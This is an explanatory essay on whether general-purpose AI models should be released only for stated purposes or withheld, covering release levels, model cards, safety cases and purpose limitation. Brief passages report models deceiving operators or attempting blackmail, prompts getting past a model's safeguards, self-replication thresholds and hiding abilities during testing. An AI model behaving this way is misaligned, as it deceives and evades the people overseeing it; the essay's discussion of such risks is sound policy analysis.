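# Should large general-purpose AI models be released only for stated purposes, or withheld?

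## What it means to release a model and to state its purpose

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, including ones its developer did not specify. The assistants ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2. Since then, developers, researchers and regulators have argued over whether and how to release these models to the public. Proposals range from publishing everything about a model to keeping it inside the company that made it, and several depend on whether the developer can say what the model is for.

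### How one model comes to do many tasks

Most earlier AI systems were task-specific, meaning they did one job, such as flagging risky loans. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build such a system. The engineers pick a task, gather examples paired with the right answers, and adjust the system until it reproduces those answers and, they hope, gets new cases right too. Doing a different job usually means building another model.

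A general-purpose language model is first trained without a particular use in mind. Its developer hides words in an enormous body of text and has the model guess them (in most chatbots, always the next word). This is called self-supervision, because the text already contains the answers and nobody has to label it. The hidden word may be in the French half of a bilingual contract, a line of computer code, or a paragraph on which antibiotics interact badly with blood thinners, so a model that has picked up some French, programming and pharmacology will guess better. People can then use the finished model as a translator, a programmer or a medical adviser, and the European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models by this breadth. Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth to the internal representation of language that the model builds during training, but they leave open whether that representation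 amounts to a grasp of meaning.

Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, with each weight setting the strength of a connection. When the model guesses wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

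Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. Wang and colleagues point out that people can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and that the developer need not know what they intend. So the person who chooses a use is often not the person who made the model.

A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Such filters are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads only a model's weights does not get them.

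### Six levels of access

To release a model is to let people outside the developer use it or have a copy of it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways developers released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 in six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and sometimes nobody outside one team knows that it exists. In December 2026, OpenAI published work by one such model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model is unreleased. Outsiders have its output, which consists of six papers and, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a proof in a language that a computer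 can check.

The next option is gradual or staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and watches for problems between steps. OpenAI published GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners in June 2026, at the Trump administration's request. Staged release is a schedule, and the model ends up at one of the other levels of access.

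Solaiman's third and fourth levels both keep the weights on computers that the developer controls. With hosted access, the third level, people can use the model only through an app or website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the image generator Midjourney v7 as its example. The fourth level is access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, so other companies can build products on it. Claude Fable 5.2 is available this way for $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent in and $40 per million tokens returned, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An API gives researchers more to work with than a chat window does, and the developer can still log and limit use.

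At the fifth level, people can download the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, among recent releases of this kind. The sixth level adds the training data, code and documentation. The research institute Ai2 released a suite of five small models this way on 30 November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. The release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, includes the training data and code along with 1,707 snapshots of the models saved partway through training, so that researchers can see when a given ability appears. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. In news stories, "open" nearly always means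 that the weights are downloadable.

Solaiman separates these levels from the question of whether access is public or gated, meaning limited to people the developer has selected. A developer can offer both kinds of access to the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and lets organisations doing beneficial work in those fields apply for Mythos.

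A model's place on the gradient also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download, takes at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. Many university groups cannot afford that. GPT-4's weights were never public, but a person with no technical training could use it through a chat window.

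The levels differ most sharply in whether a developer can withdraw the model after release. It can switch off a hosted model or an API. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI has set a date for doing so with GPT-5.6, despite complaints from users who prefer it to its successor. Switching a model off ends future use but does not undo what people have already done with it. A developer cannot switch off a downloadable or fully open model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone with a saved copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* notes that the developer cannot shut down systems that others have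 built on the weights.

Gating a download offers limited protection because approved users can pass the file on. Solaiman calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism but grants that it still creates some barrier. A staged release can be reversed only until the weights get out, and the developer may not control when that happens. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days in. A developer that keeps a model fully closed can still release it later in any form, as long as nobody steals it first.

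### What it means to state a purpose

The idea of an intended use comes from the regulation of ordinary products. A manufacturer declares what a product is for, and that declaration determines what evidence the manufacturer must provide. Under the European Union's rules for medical devices, the intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. A company that sells a thermometer for newborns therefore needs evidence about newborns. Regulators took the same approach to task-specific AI in hiring, credit and housing. Wang and colleagues describe how an evaluation in these areas can check whether a system is fit for the job its maker built it to do.

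AI developers have their own version in the model card, a short document that accompanies a model. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019. Their template, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces, has an "Intended Use" field with three parts: primary uses, primary users, and out-of-scope uses. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) contains a filled-in example for a small application that uses a language model to describe footballers from match data. The application's main purpose is educational. Professional scouting is out of scope, partly because the data are old but mainly because the application does too little. Questions unrelated to the data are also out of scope. Such a card states a purpose in the full sense, because the developer declares the use, its setting and its users before release.

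The developer of a general-purpose model does not have to state a specific purpose. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a field for whether the model was tailored to specific tasks "or built as a general-purpose tool", and either answer is acceptable. A developer can therefore fill in the field honestly and rule out very few uses. Some developers leave the field out. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a keyword search found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. The sample is small, and a keyword search does not show how carefully those sections were written.

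A model is easier to test when it has a definite purpose. Suppose a company sells hospitals a speech-transcription model for doctors dictating letters. A tester can record doctors dictating, including their accents, drug names and background noise, have people type out the correct text, and count the words the model gets wrong. A second tester with the same recordings will get about the same figure. If a hospital then uses the model to transcribe emergency calls, it is clearly using it outside the setting the company tested. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make this kind of test work: it has an obvious target, the range of inputs is limited, and others can reproduce the result.

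Now suppose the hospital buys a chatbot sold for any use. One doctor has it draft the letter, another checks a dose with it, a nurse translates for a patient, and a manager builds a staff rota. Their children use the same model for homework. No set of test cases represents all these uses, so testers measure general abilities such as reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on a particular real job "often quite tenuous".

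The two cases differ in how much the seller has committed itself to, not in the underlying technology. The transcription product might itself be a fine-tuned general-purpose model, which Wang and colleagues would still count as general-purpose, and a company could sell a chatbot for one narrow setting.

### Three questions, and four views

Arguments about release often conflate three largely separate questions: whether the developer has stated a purpose, whether that statement binds the people who use the model, and whether the developer makes the model available to others at all and, if so, whether it releases the weights.

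In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that what a developer says about a model's use can differ widely from what users are obliged to do. They examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had some sort of model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Permissive licences, which let people use a model for anything, covered 61.4%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not refer to it, and most of the models carry a standard software licence that does not allow for such limits. Stable Diffusion's card, by contrast, lists out-of-scope uses, and its licence forbids certain uses.

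| Model | Has the developer stated a purpose? | Does it bind users? | What leaves the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No single use | Safeguards restrict some cybersecurity and biology requests | Hosted use only |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, cybersecurity or biomedical research | Yes, organisations must apply | Hosted use only |
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | Yes, in the model card | In law, through the licence | The weights |
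| Qwen | Limits on use, in a separate policy | Doubtful, since the licence is permissive | The weights |

Four views follow from different answers:

- **No release without a defined and tested use.** A developer should name a use and show that the model is safe for it before anyone outside gets the model.
- **Release bound to a purpose.** Models may go out, but law, licence or control of access should hold users to the purpose the developer declared.
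- **Withholding.** The most capable models should stay with their developers, whatever purpose anyone states for them.
- **Release without conditions on use.** Developers should publish weights, preferably with data and code, because science needs models that anyone can study and put to uses nobody foresaw.

Some of these views are compatible. Someone who wants a use tested before release will often want users held to it afterwards, and someone can favour withholding a handful of models and releasing the rest unconditionally. Many people vary their answer with a model's capability. Partnership on AI sorts models into three classes, from narrow tools to the frontier, and gives developers different advice for each class and type of release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model's openness depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks. *The 2026 Singapore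 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that making some models' weights public might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models' weights private might hold back open science or concentrate power.

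## The case that a model with no defined use cannot be shown to be safe

The view that developers should define and test a use before releasing a model comes largely from safety engineering. The field began around 1950 with the risks of space flight and some military equipment, and now covers aircraft, cars and medical devices. Safety engineers ask whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place, and rarely whether a machine is safe in general. The seller of an all-purpose chatbot has specified neither the job nor the place. Khlaaf (2023) set out this objection in detail in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

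### From setting to hazard to tolerable risk

Khlaaf starts by defining safety as keeping a system from harming people, property or the natural environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such harm, and risk combines how likely the hazard is to occur with how severe the result would be.

Engineers assess a system's safety in a fixed order. They describe the system and where it will operate, list the hazards that could arise there, and estimate the risk of each. They also decide how much risk from each hazard they can tolerate. If an estimate is too high, they add a safeguard and estimate again until the remaining risk is acceptable.

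This whole procedure depends on the description at the start. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its engineers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who knew only the robot's design could not list the hazards in either workplace.

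Khlaaf calls this description the operational design domain, a term she takes from work on self-driving cars. It sets out the conditions of use for which engineers design a system and assess its safety. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so an assessor has to know in which conditions the maker claims it is safe. General-purpose models have no such domain. Khlaaf argues that this makes evaluating their safety "intractable", because they have too many applications, each with its own risks.

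Khlaaf compares evaluating AI models with certifying aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and nobody has a standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore thinks that trying to evaluate a general-purpose model for all conceivable tasks is unproductive, and that anyone who wants to deploy one in many domains should assess the risks of each intended use separately.

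Khlaaf distinguishes safety from training models to follow instructions and respect human values, which developers might cite in their defense. Such training helps a system do what its designers want, but even a system that does exactly that can hurt people. For example, a model asked by a doctor to shorten a patient's notes may leave out an important detail.

### One hazard, worked through

Khlaaf lists things for assessors to consider when looking for hazards. The list covers 17 application domains, from arts and culture to security and defence, and eight roles, including the end user, the person a model makes a judgement about, and the worker who labels its training data. It also covers six "vectors", the parts of a system through which harm can arise, such as its data or its interface. Together these give 17 × 8 × 6 = 816 combinations. Khlaaf also lists 19 protected characteristics, such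 as age, race and disability, and pairing each combination with each characteristic gives 15,504.

Khlaaf does not do this multiplication herself, and it only illustrates the scale of the task. Many combinations would be empty, but a single domain such as human health covers many separate uses. The more useful result is that the 816 combinations fall to 48 when a developer names a domain, and a team could work through 48.

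The table shows the entry for a skin-cancer classifier in Khlaaf's template, beside an invented entry for a general-purpose model that summarises hospital patients' notes at shift change. Each risk rating combines a severity number, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with a frequency letter, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

| Field | Khlaaf's example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Training images under-represent some groups | Summary omits a drug allergy |
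| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | Doctor prescribes from the summary without opening the notes |
| Domain | Human health | Human health |
| Role | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | The trained model |
| Protected characteristic | Race | Health status, since chronically ill patients have the longest notes |
| Asset | Data | Data |
| Possible effect | Missed skin cancer | Severe or fatal allergic reaction |
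| Risk rating | 2B (critical, probable) | 1C (catastrophic, occasional) |
| Safeguard | Left blank | Software copies the allergy list from the hospital's records into every summary |
| Rating afterwards | Left blank | 1D (catastrophic, remote) |

The frequency in the invented entry might be calculated as follows. The hospital produces 100 summaries a week for patients with a serious drug allergy, and tests on old notes show that the model omits the allergy from one in 50, or two a week. If doctors prescribe the wrong drug after one in 100 of these omissions, a patient receives it about once a year. Suppose the hospital copies the allergy list into every summary, and doctors overlook it one time in 20. A patient would then receive the wrong drug about once every 19 years, and the hospital and its regulator can argue about whether that is tolerable.

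Nearly every number here describes the hospital, including how many patients have allergies and how rushed the doctors are. A second hospital, where a pharmacist checks every prescription, would get a different risk estimate for the same model. If a student uses the model to summarise a novel and it leaves out a minor character, there is no hazard to rate.

The calculation also exposes the weakest part of Khlaaf's method, estimating how often a model will fail. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but nobody can work out a machine-learning model's failure rate from its design, because the design determines only how the model learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf calls this an open problem and leaves it outside her paper. Testers at the hospital could measure omissions on old notes, but their figure would hold only for notes of that kind. Defining a use therefore makes an assessment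 possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone can complete it.

### Scoped and unscoped systems

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined use. They apply this to existing products as well as imagined ones, saying that the race towards AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper). They want researchers to build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

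Gebru and Torres's conclusion goes further than their argument about testing supports. If nobody can test a system, nobody has shown that it is safe or that it is dangerous. Safety engineers close this gap by requiring the maker to prove safety first. An aircraft maker, for example, must demonstrate that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Someone who accepts that rule for AI can reach Gebru and Torres's conclusion, but someone who thinks software should be available until it proves harmful can accept everything they say about testing and still disagree.

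Defining a system's use makes it possible to find and reduce specific hazards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because the researchers knew the use, they could name a specific hazard, a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. They checked 2,160 dosing decisions and found that the model recommended such a jump in 35% of them, against 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After they retrained the model with a penalty for large jumps, its figure fell to 8%.

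In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that the industry cannot guarantee that generative models will follow their safety instructions, and cites studies in which models deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He argues that more specialised systems "won't misbehave that way" because they operate within much narrower limits. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software. He wants companies to concentrate on tools built for particular problems, partly because these often work better, as he argues in *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025).

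Limiting a model to a single job removes only one family of failures. Marcus is right that a protein predictor cannot blackmail anyone, since it cannot compose a threat, but other single-purpose systems have harmed people. Habli and colleagues note that an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, and that the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its San Francisco service in 2023 after a series of injuries to pedestrians. They also report that engineers are building language models into self-driving vehicles, so a buyer may not be able to tell from a product's narrow purpose what kind of model is inside it.

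### Why testing at the point of use may come too late

If safety depends on the setting, it seems natural to leave the assessment to whoever chooses the setting, since the hospital, unlike the model's developer, knows its wards. The European Commission took roughly this approach in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which put its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. Because the draft defined these systems by their use, developers of models with no predetermined use largely escaped those duties.

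Kak, Myers West and colleagues (2023) argue in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that this would fail because a company building on a model usually cannot examine its training data or find out where the developer's testing was limited. The AI Now Institute, the research organisation that led the work, counted more than 50 signatories to the brief. In the example above, the hospital could measure omissions in the notes it had, but it could not find out whether the developer had tested the model on, say, notes written partly in Polish. The developer could find out, and usually has more money for such work.

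Kak and colleagues add that some harms come with the model however it is used. Models have memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data and reproduced them, and have produced hate speech. They write that these problems "can only be addressed" in the general-purpose model itself. That is too strong, because a company can filter phone numbers out of a model's answers, just as the hospital in the example can take allergies from its own records. Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for drones, in which a separate monitor limits the commands that an AI component can send to the propellers. But such safeguards work only against faults that somebody downstream knows about, so the point about missing information is more persuasive.

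The brief also warns against relying on a stated purpose. EU member states had proposed exempting developers who "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in their instructions, provided the developers had no good reason to expect misuse. By adding one sentence to its instructions, a developer could have passed responsibility to companies less able to carry it. Kak and colleagues compare this to online privacy notices, which seldom inform anyone. The Act did eventually place direct rules on general-purpose models, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI*.

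They ask for scrutiny before release and throughout a model's life, rather than a ban. They accept that a developer can do useful checks without knowing the eventual use, for example on the data and on the model's biases, but warn that no stable standard covers the full range of harms. This is in tension with the claim that undefined systems cannot be properly tested, which Gebru also helped to write. The two positions could both hold if checks before release can find some faults, but only a test in a particular setting can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

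### The comparison with other multi-use tools

People have always sold tools without knowing what buyers would do with them. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses the knife as an example. Cooks, surgeons, campers and murderers all use knives, and no authority assesses a knife for every use before a shop may sell it. Governments and institutions instead make rules for particular uses and places. Airlines keep knives out of the cabin, hospitals count their instruments so that none is left inside a patient, states license surgeons, and courts punish people who stab others. On this view, a general-purpose model is like a Swiss army knife with far more blades.

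Coglianese and Crum agree with Khlaaf that harm depends largely on how people use the technology, and they think it impossible to list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Unlike Khlaaf, they conclude that regulators should require developers and users to manage their own risks actively, since no detailed rule could fit every use. They expect liability after the fact to work poorly because harms are hard to monitor.

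The comparison with knives answers the claim that a tool must have one declared use before it can be sold responsibly, but it helps less with the worry about hidden faults. A knife's sharpness is obvious to a cook, but a doctor reading a fluent summary cannot see that a line is missing. The rules for knives also took a very long time to accumulate, and Coglianese and Crum concede that AI makes the problem much greater. A hospital that actively manages its risks will still have to fill in something like Khlaaf's table. Coglianese and Crum's proposal moves that work to the people who choose the use, who, according to Kak and colleagues, lack the information to do it.

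### Assessing a component before anyone knows the product

Safety engineers sometimes assess things without knowing exactly where they will be used. McDermid and colleagues point to an international standard for car electronics that allows for a "safety element out of context", a component that its maker analyses independently of any particular vehicle. This precedent complicates Khlaaf's aviation comparison, because it means that engineers can assess something less than a complete product.

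One of the three had advised on such a component, a flat electric motor for cars, and found the analysis difficult. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to each front wheel and a single one to the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing an actual car. A language model has many more possible uses than the motor had layouts, so the precedent gives little reason to think that a model could be analysed in the same way.

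McDermid and colleagues respond to this difficulty by dividing safety assessment in two. "Upstream" work assesses a model's general abilities, "downstream" work assesses a product in its setting, and they want the upstream results to inform the downstream assessment. Chemical engineers already look for hazards by applying prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than" to each flow in a plant. Upstream testers could produce a similar list of the ways a model tends to go wrong, and downstream assessors could ask what each would mean in their own setting. A hospital with such a list would know to check for omissions such as the missing allergy.

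This would answer much of the complaint about missing information, if developers supplied the lists and kept them current. McDermid and colleagues describe the idea as speculative and call for research on it. They also suggest dividing the work among regulators. A maritime authority would judge an AI that plans ships' voyages, and a national AI regulator would deal with dangers that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. Someone would still have to assess each use, and that may never happen if the use falls outside every regulator's field or nobody tells the regulator about it.

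### Testing for dangerous capabilities whatever the use

Some abilities seem alarming in any setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, sets thresholds for four of them: acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Testers can look for these without knowing what any customer wants the model for. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested its biological, cyber and software abilities. The American institute also found that carefully worded prompts could get past the model's safeguards and make it help with harmful requests.

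McDermid and colleagues compare a model's dangerous capabilities to an aircraft engine bursting, which can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers analyze such an event separately because its effects spread so far. The comparison is a good argument for testing dangerous capabilities before release, and the best answer to the claim that there is nothing to test without a defined use.

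It leaves Khlaaf's basic premise intact, however. Habli and colleagues consider a typical threshold, the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. For harm to follow, the non-expert must be hostile, have access to the model, and have the materials to act on what it provides. They argue that a model cannot produce the harm on its own. The testers have therefore assumed a hostile user and a dangerous setting. This is sensible when the developer has declared neither, but it covers only the settings that the testers think of, so a model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still leave allergies out of patients' notes.

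The strength of the evidence is a further difficulty. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability shows much when nobody fully understands the model. They also observe that traditional engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to get round the safeguards of the models they discuss succeeded tens of percent of the time. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends, as they say, on the use. (How much harm a capability adds to what people can already do, the marginal risk, is a separate question.)

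### Combining the two in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues propose a form of safety case for AI called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument.

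They build the safety argument from modules. The top module is an ethical argument about matters such as who benefits and who bears the risk. It rests on an argument about the whole system in its setting, which in the hospital would include the software, the doctors and the pharmacist. That argument rests on one about the model. For a model trained for a single purpose, the evidence concerns its data and its performance at that job. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues, for each dangerous capability, either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that some control prevents it. The developer could therefore write this bottom module once, and every hospital, bank and shipping company could build on it.

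Habli and colleagues conclude that context is key but that assurance about capabilities is essential. They prefer not to label a behaviour such as hiding abilities during testing as either safe or unsafe. They say developers should establish with high confidence that their models do not behave that way, and someone should assess safety as soon as the setting is known. This account is better than either side's alone because it gives developers work to do before release without treating that work as a finding of safety. Habli and colleagues also concede Khlaaf's main point, since a developer with no application in view can complete only the bottom module.

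The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their long history suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence for it, and that industries have adopted safety cases largely because they seem sensible. Done badly, safety cases turn into paperwork, a danger revealed by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. This is also a problem for Khlaaf's proposal, because a rule that required a separate assessment for every use of a popular model could generate an enormous number of documents that nobody reads.

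### Untested deployment, or release itself?

Khlaaf's demand applies to people who deploy a model for some use. Marcus likewise objects to deploying general-purpose models for everything. Kak and colleagues want checks before release, and only Gebru and Torres object to building such systems. Khlaaf's premises justify a rule against release only if release will lead to untested deployments that nobody can stop at the point of use.

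How plausible this is depends on the kind of release. When a company opens a chatbot to the public for any purpose, it releases and deploys the model at the same time. Patients, students and people in distress use it directly, with no hospital or bank in between to assess that use. Khlaaf's argument therefore applies most strongly to the closed, hosted products that the public uses most, although arguments about release usually focus on downloadable weights. Restricting access doesn't fully answer this argument. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedicine, but in Khlaaf's terms biomedicine is a domain containing many uses, and each would need its own assessment.

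When a model is offered through an API, another company usually chooses the use, and a regulator could require that company to assess it and the developer to provide the necessary information. When the weights are published, the risk depends largely on who downloads them. A researcher who studies a model on a university computer puts no patient at risk from a missing allergy, so Khlaaf's argument gives little reason to prevent it. If the developer also publishes the training data and test results, a hospital that downloads the model can examine them, as customers of a closed model cannot, which removes part of Kak and colleagues' complaint. But a clinic that tests nothing can download the same file, and the developer may never learn that the clinic exists. To prevent this, a developer would need some way to hold later users to the tested use, as purpose limitation tries to do for personal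 data.

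## The case for binding every model to a purpose

Purpose limitation began as a rule about personal files. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* traces it to a set of privacy principles from 1973, which said that people must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who collects personal data to name specific, explicit and legitimate purposes by the time of collection, and forbids them to process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Otherwise an organisation could use stored data for anything. China, South Africa and California have similar rules.

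Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want to extend the rule to trained AI models. They circulated their proposal in January 2024, and a law journal published it in 2025.

### Where data protection law stops

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Once a hospital has removed everything that could identify its patients, the GDPR no longer limits what anyone does with the records. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank as a warning. It holds health data that volunteers gave for medical research, and in November 2023 The Observer reported that insurance companies had received some of it.

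A trained model can fall outside the rule in the same way. Its weights record patterns across many patients, and lawyers do not usually treat them as personal data, though this may not hold for language models that have memorised parts of their training text. When somebody runs the model on a new person, the result is personal data and the GDPR applies again. But it then protects the new person, and the purpose for which the patients gave their data no longer restricts how the model is used.

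The rule is also weak where it does apply. An organisation that wants to reuse data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it can skip this step if it obtains consent. Medical researchers often ask for broad consent to many future uses. Britain's version of the rule now allows more reuse, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added purposes that count as compatible, as RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) explains.

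### Two definitions and two duties

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's first definition lets people train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Their second covers datasets, including anonymised ones. It requires anyone who trains a model on a dataset to be able to prove the purposes for which the data was originally collected, and to keep the model's training and use within them. Without the second definition, a company that could not get the model could get the data and build its own.

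Anyone who trains or reuses a model would have two initial duties. They would have to check that the purpose of the data fits the purpose of the model, and trace the data's origin if they got it from someone else. They would also have to assess what else people could do with the model, including things the developer does not intend.

If that assessment turns up a high-risk secondary use, the developer must register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect this requirement to cover models that people could use for any purpose on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applications. They also expect it to cover models that reach very many people, for example through office software, and powerful open-source models.

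A developer who wants to publish the weights of a registered model must then wait for the authority's decision. The authority can permit publication or require hosted access, which makes the developer responsible for admitting only users whose purposes fit. Independent researchers could still examine the hosted model. If the weights are published, the developer must publish the risk assessment with them.

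### A hospital's model and an insurer's hotline

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a research group at a public university hospital that wants to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings. The researchers anonymise both and train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech.

An insurer then wants to use the model to assess applicants. It can buy the model from the hospital, or obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own. Either way, it can run the model on calls to its hotline. The GDPR applies at that point, but callers who refuse consent may be unable to get insurance. The insurer could also put the model inside a larger one that calculates risk, so that neither its staff nor the caller would ever see a diagnosis.

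The first definition would stop the sale of the model for this use, and the second would stop the insurer from training its own. Under the forward-looking duty, the researchers would have had to ask, before training anything, who else might want to detect depression from a voice. Employers and insurers are obvious answers. The researchers would have had to register the model, and the authority could have told them to host it and give access to psychiatric clinics but not insurers.

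The transfer breaks a promise to patients and also makes the model's flags less reliable, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the model recognises 80% of people with depression and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a clinic where half of 1,000 patients are depressed, it flags 450 people, 50 of them wrongly. On the hotline, where perhaps 80 of 1,000 callers are depressed, the same model flags 156 people, and 92 of them, more than half, are not depressed. Safety engineers would say that the insurer has taken the model outside its operational design domain.

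Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give two main reasons for the rule. The first is trust, since people may stop volunteering for medical research if the results can end up with an insurer. The second is that, by sharing their data, the patients enabled whoever holds the model to guess at the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record, including the callers, who never took part in the study. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this ability informational power, and they want the law to control who holds it, not only each use of it. They regard a freely circulating model as a risk even before anyone runs it.

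The second reason is more original, and it explains why individual privacy rights are a poor remedy. The patients cannot object on the callers' behalf, and a caller who needs insurance cannot realistically refuse.

### A model trained on web text

The hospital's recordings came with a single purpose, whereas text from the web was written for millions of different ones. A training set of only three pages could contain a recipe, a post in a support forum for people with depression, and a court judgment. The cook wanted to help other cooks, the forum member wanted sympathy, and the court had a duty to publish. No single use of a model falls within all three purposes, so on a strict reading of the first definition nobody may train a model on these pages, or on a set that adds billions more.

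The developer could reply that the collector's purpose is the one that counts. A company that copies web pages to train a general-purpose model collected them for that purpose, so it satisfies the definition, but the definition then rules out nothing. The need to choose whose purpose counts is hard to see in the hospital example, because the patients and the researchers had agreed on the purpose.

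A middle reading would require only that the purpose of the data be compatible with that of the model, which is how Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier word the second definition on their project page. Their paper leaves open whether secondary purposes must match the original ones or merely be compatible with them. If compatibility is enough, one could argue that summarising contracts is compatible with publishing a judgment, while screening job applicants for depression is not compatible with running a support forum. But someone would have to decide this for each use, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the GDPR's criteria for compatibility far too vague.

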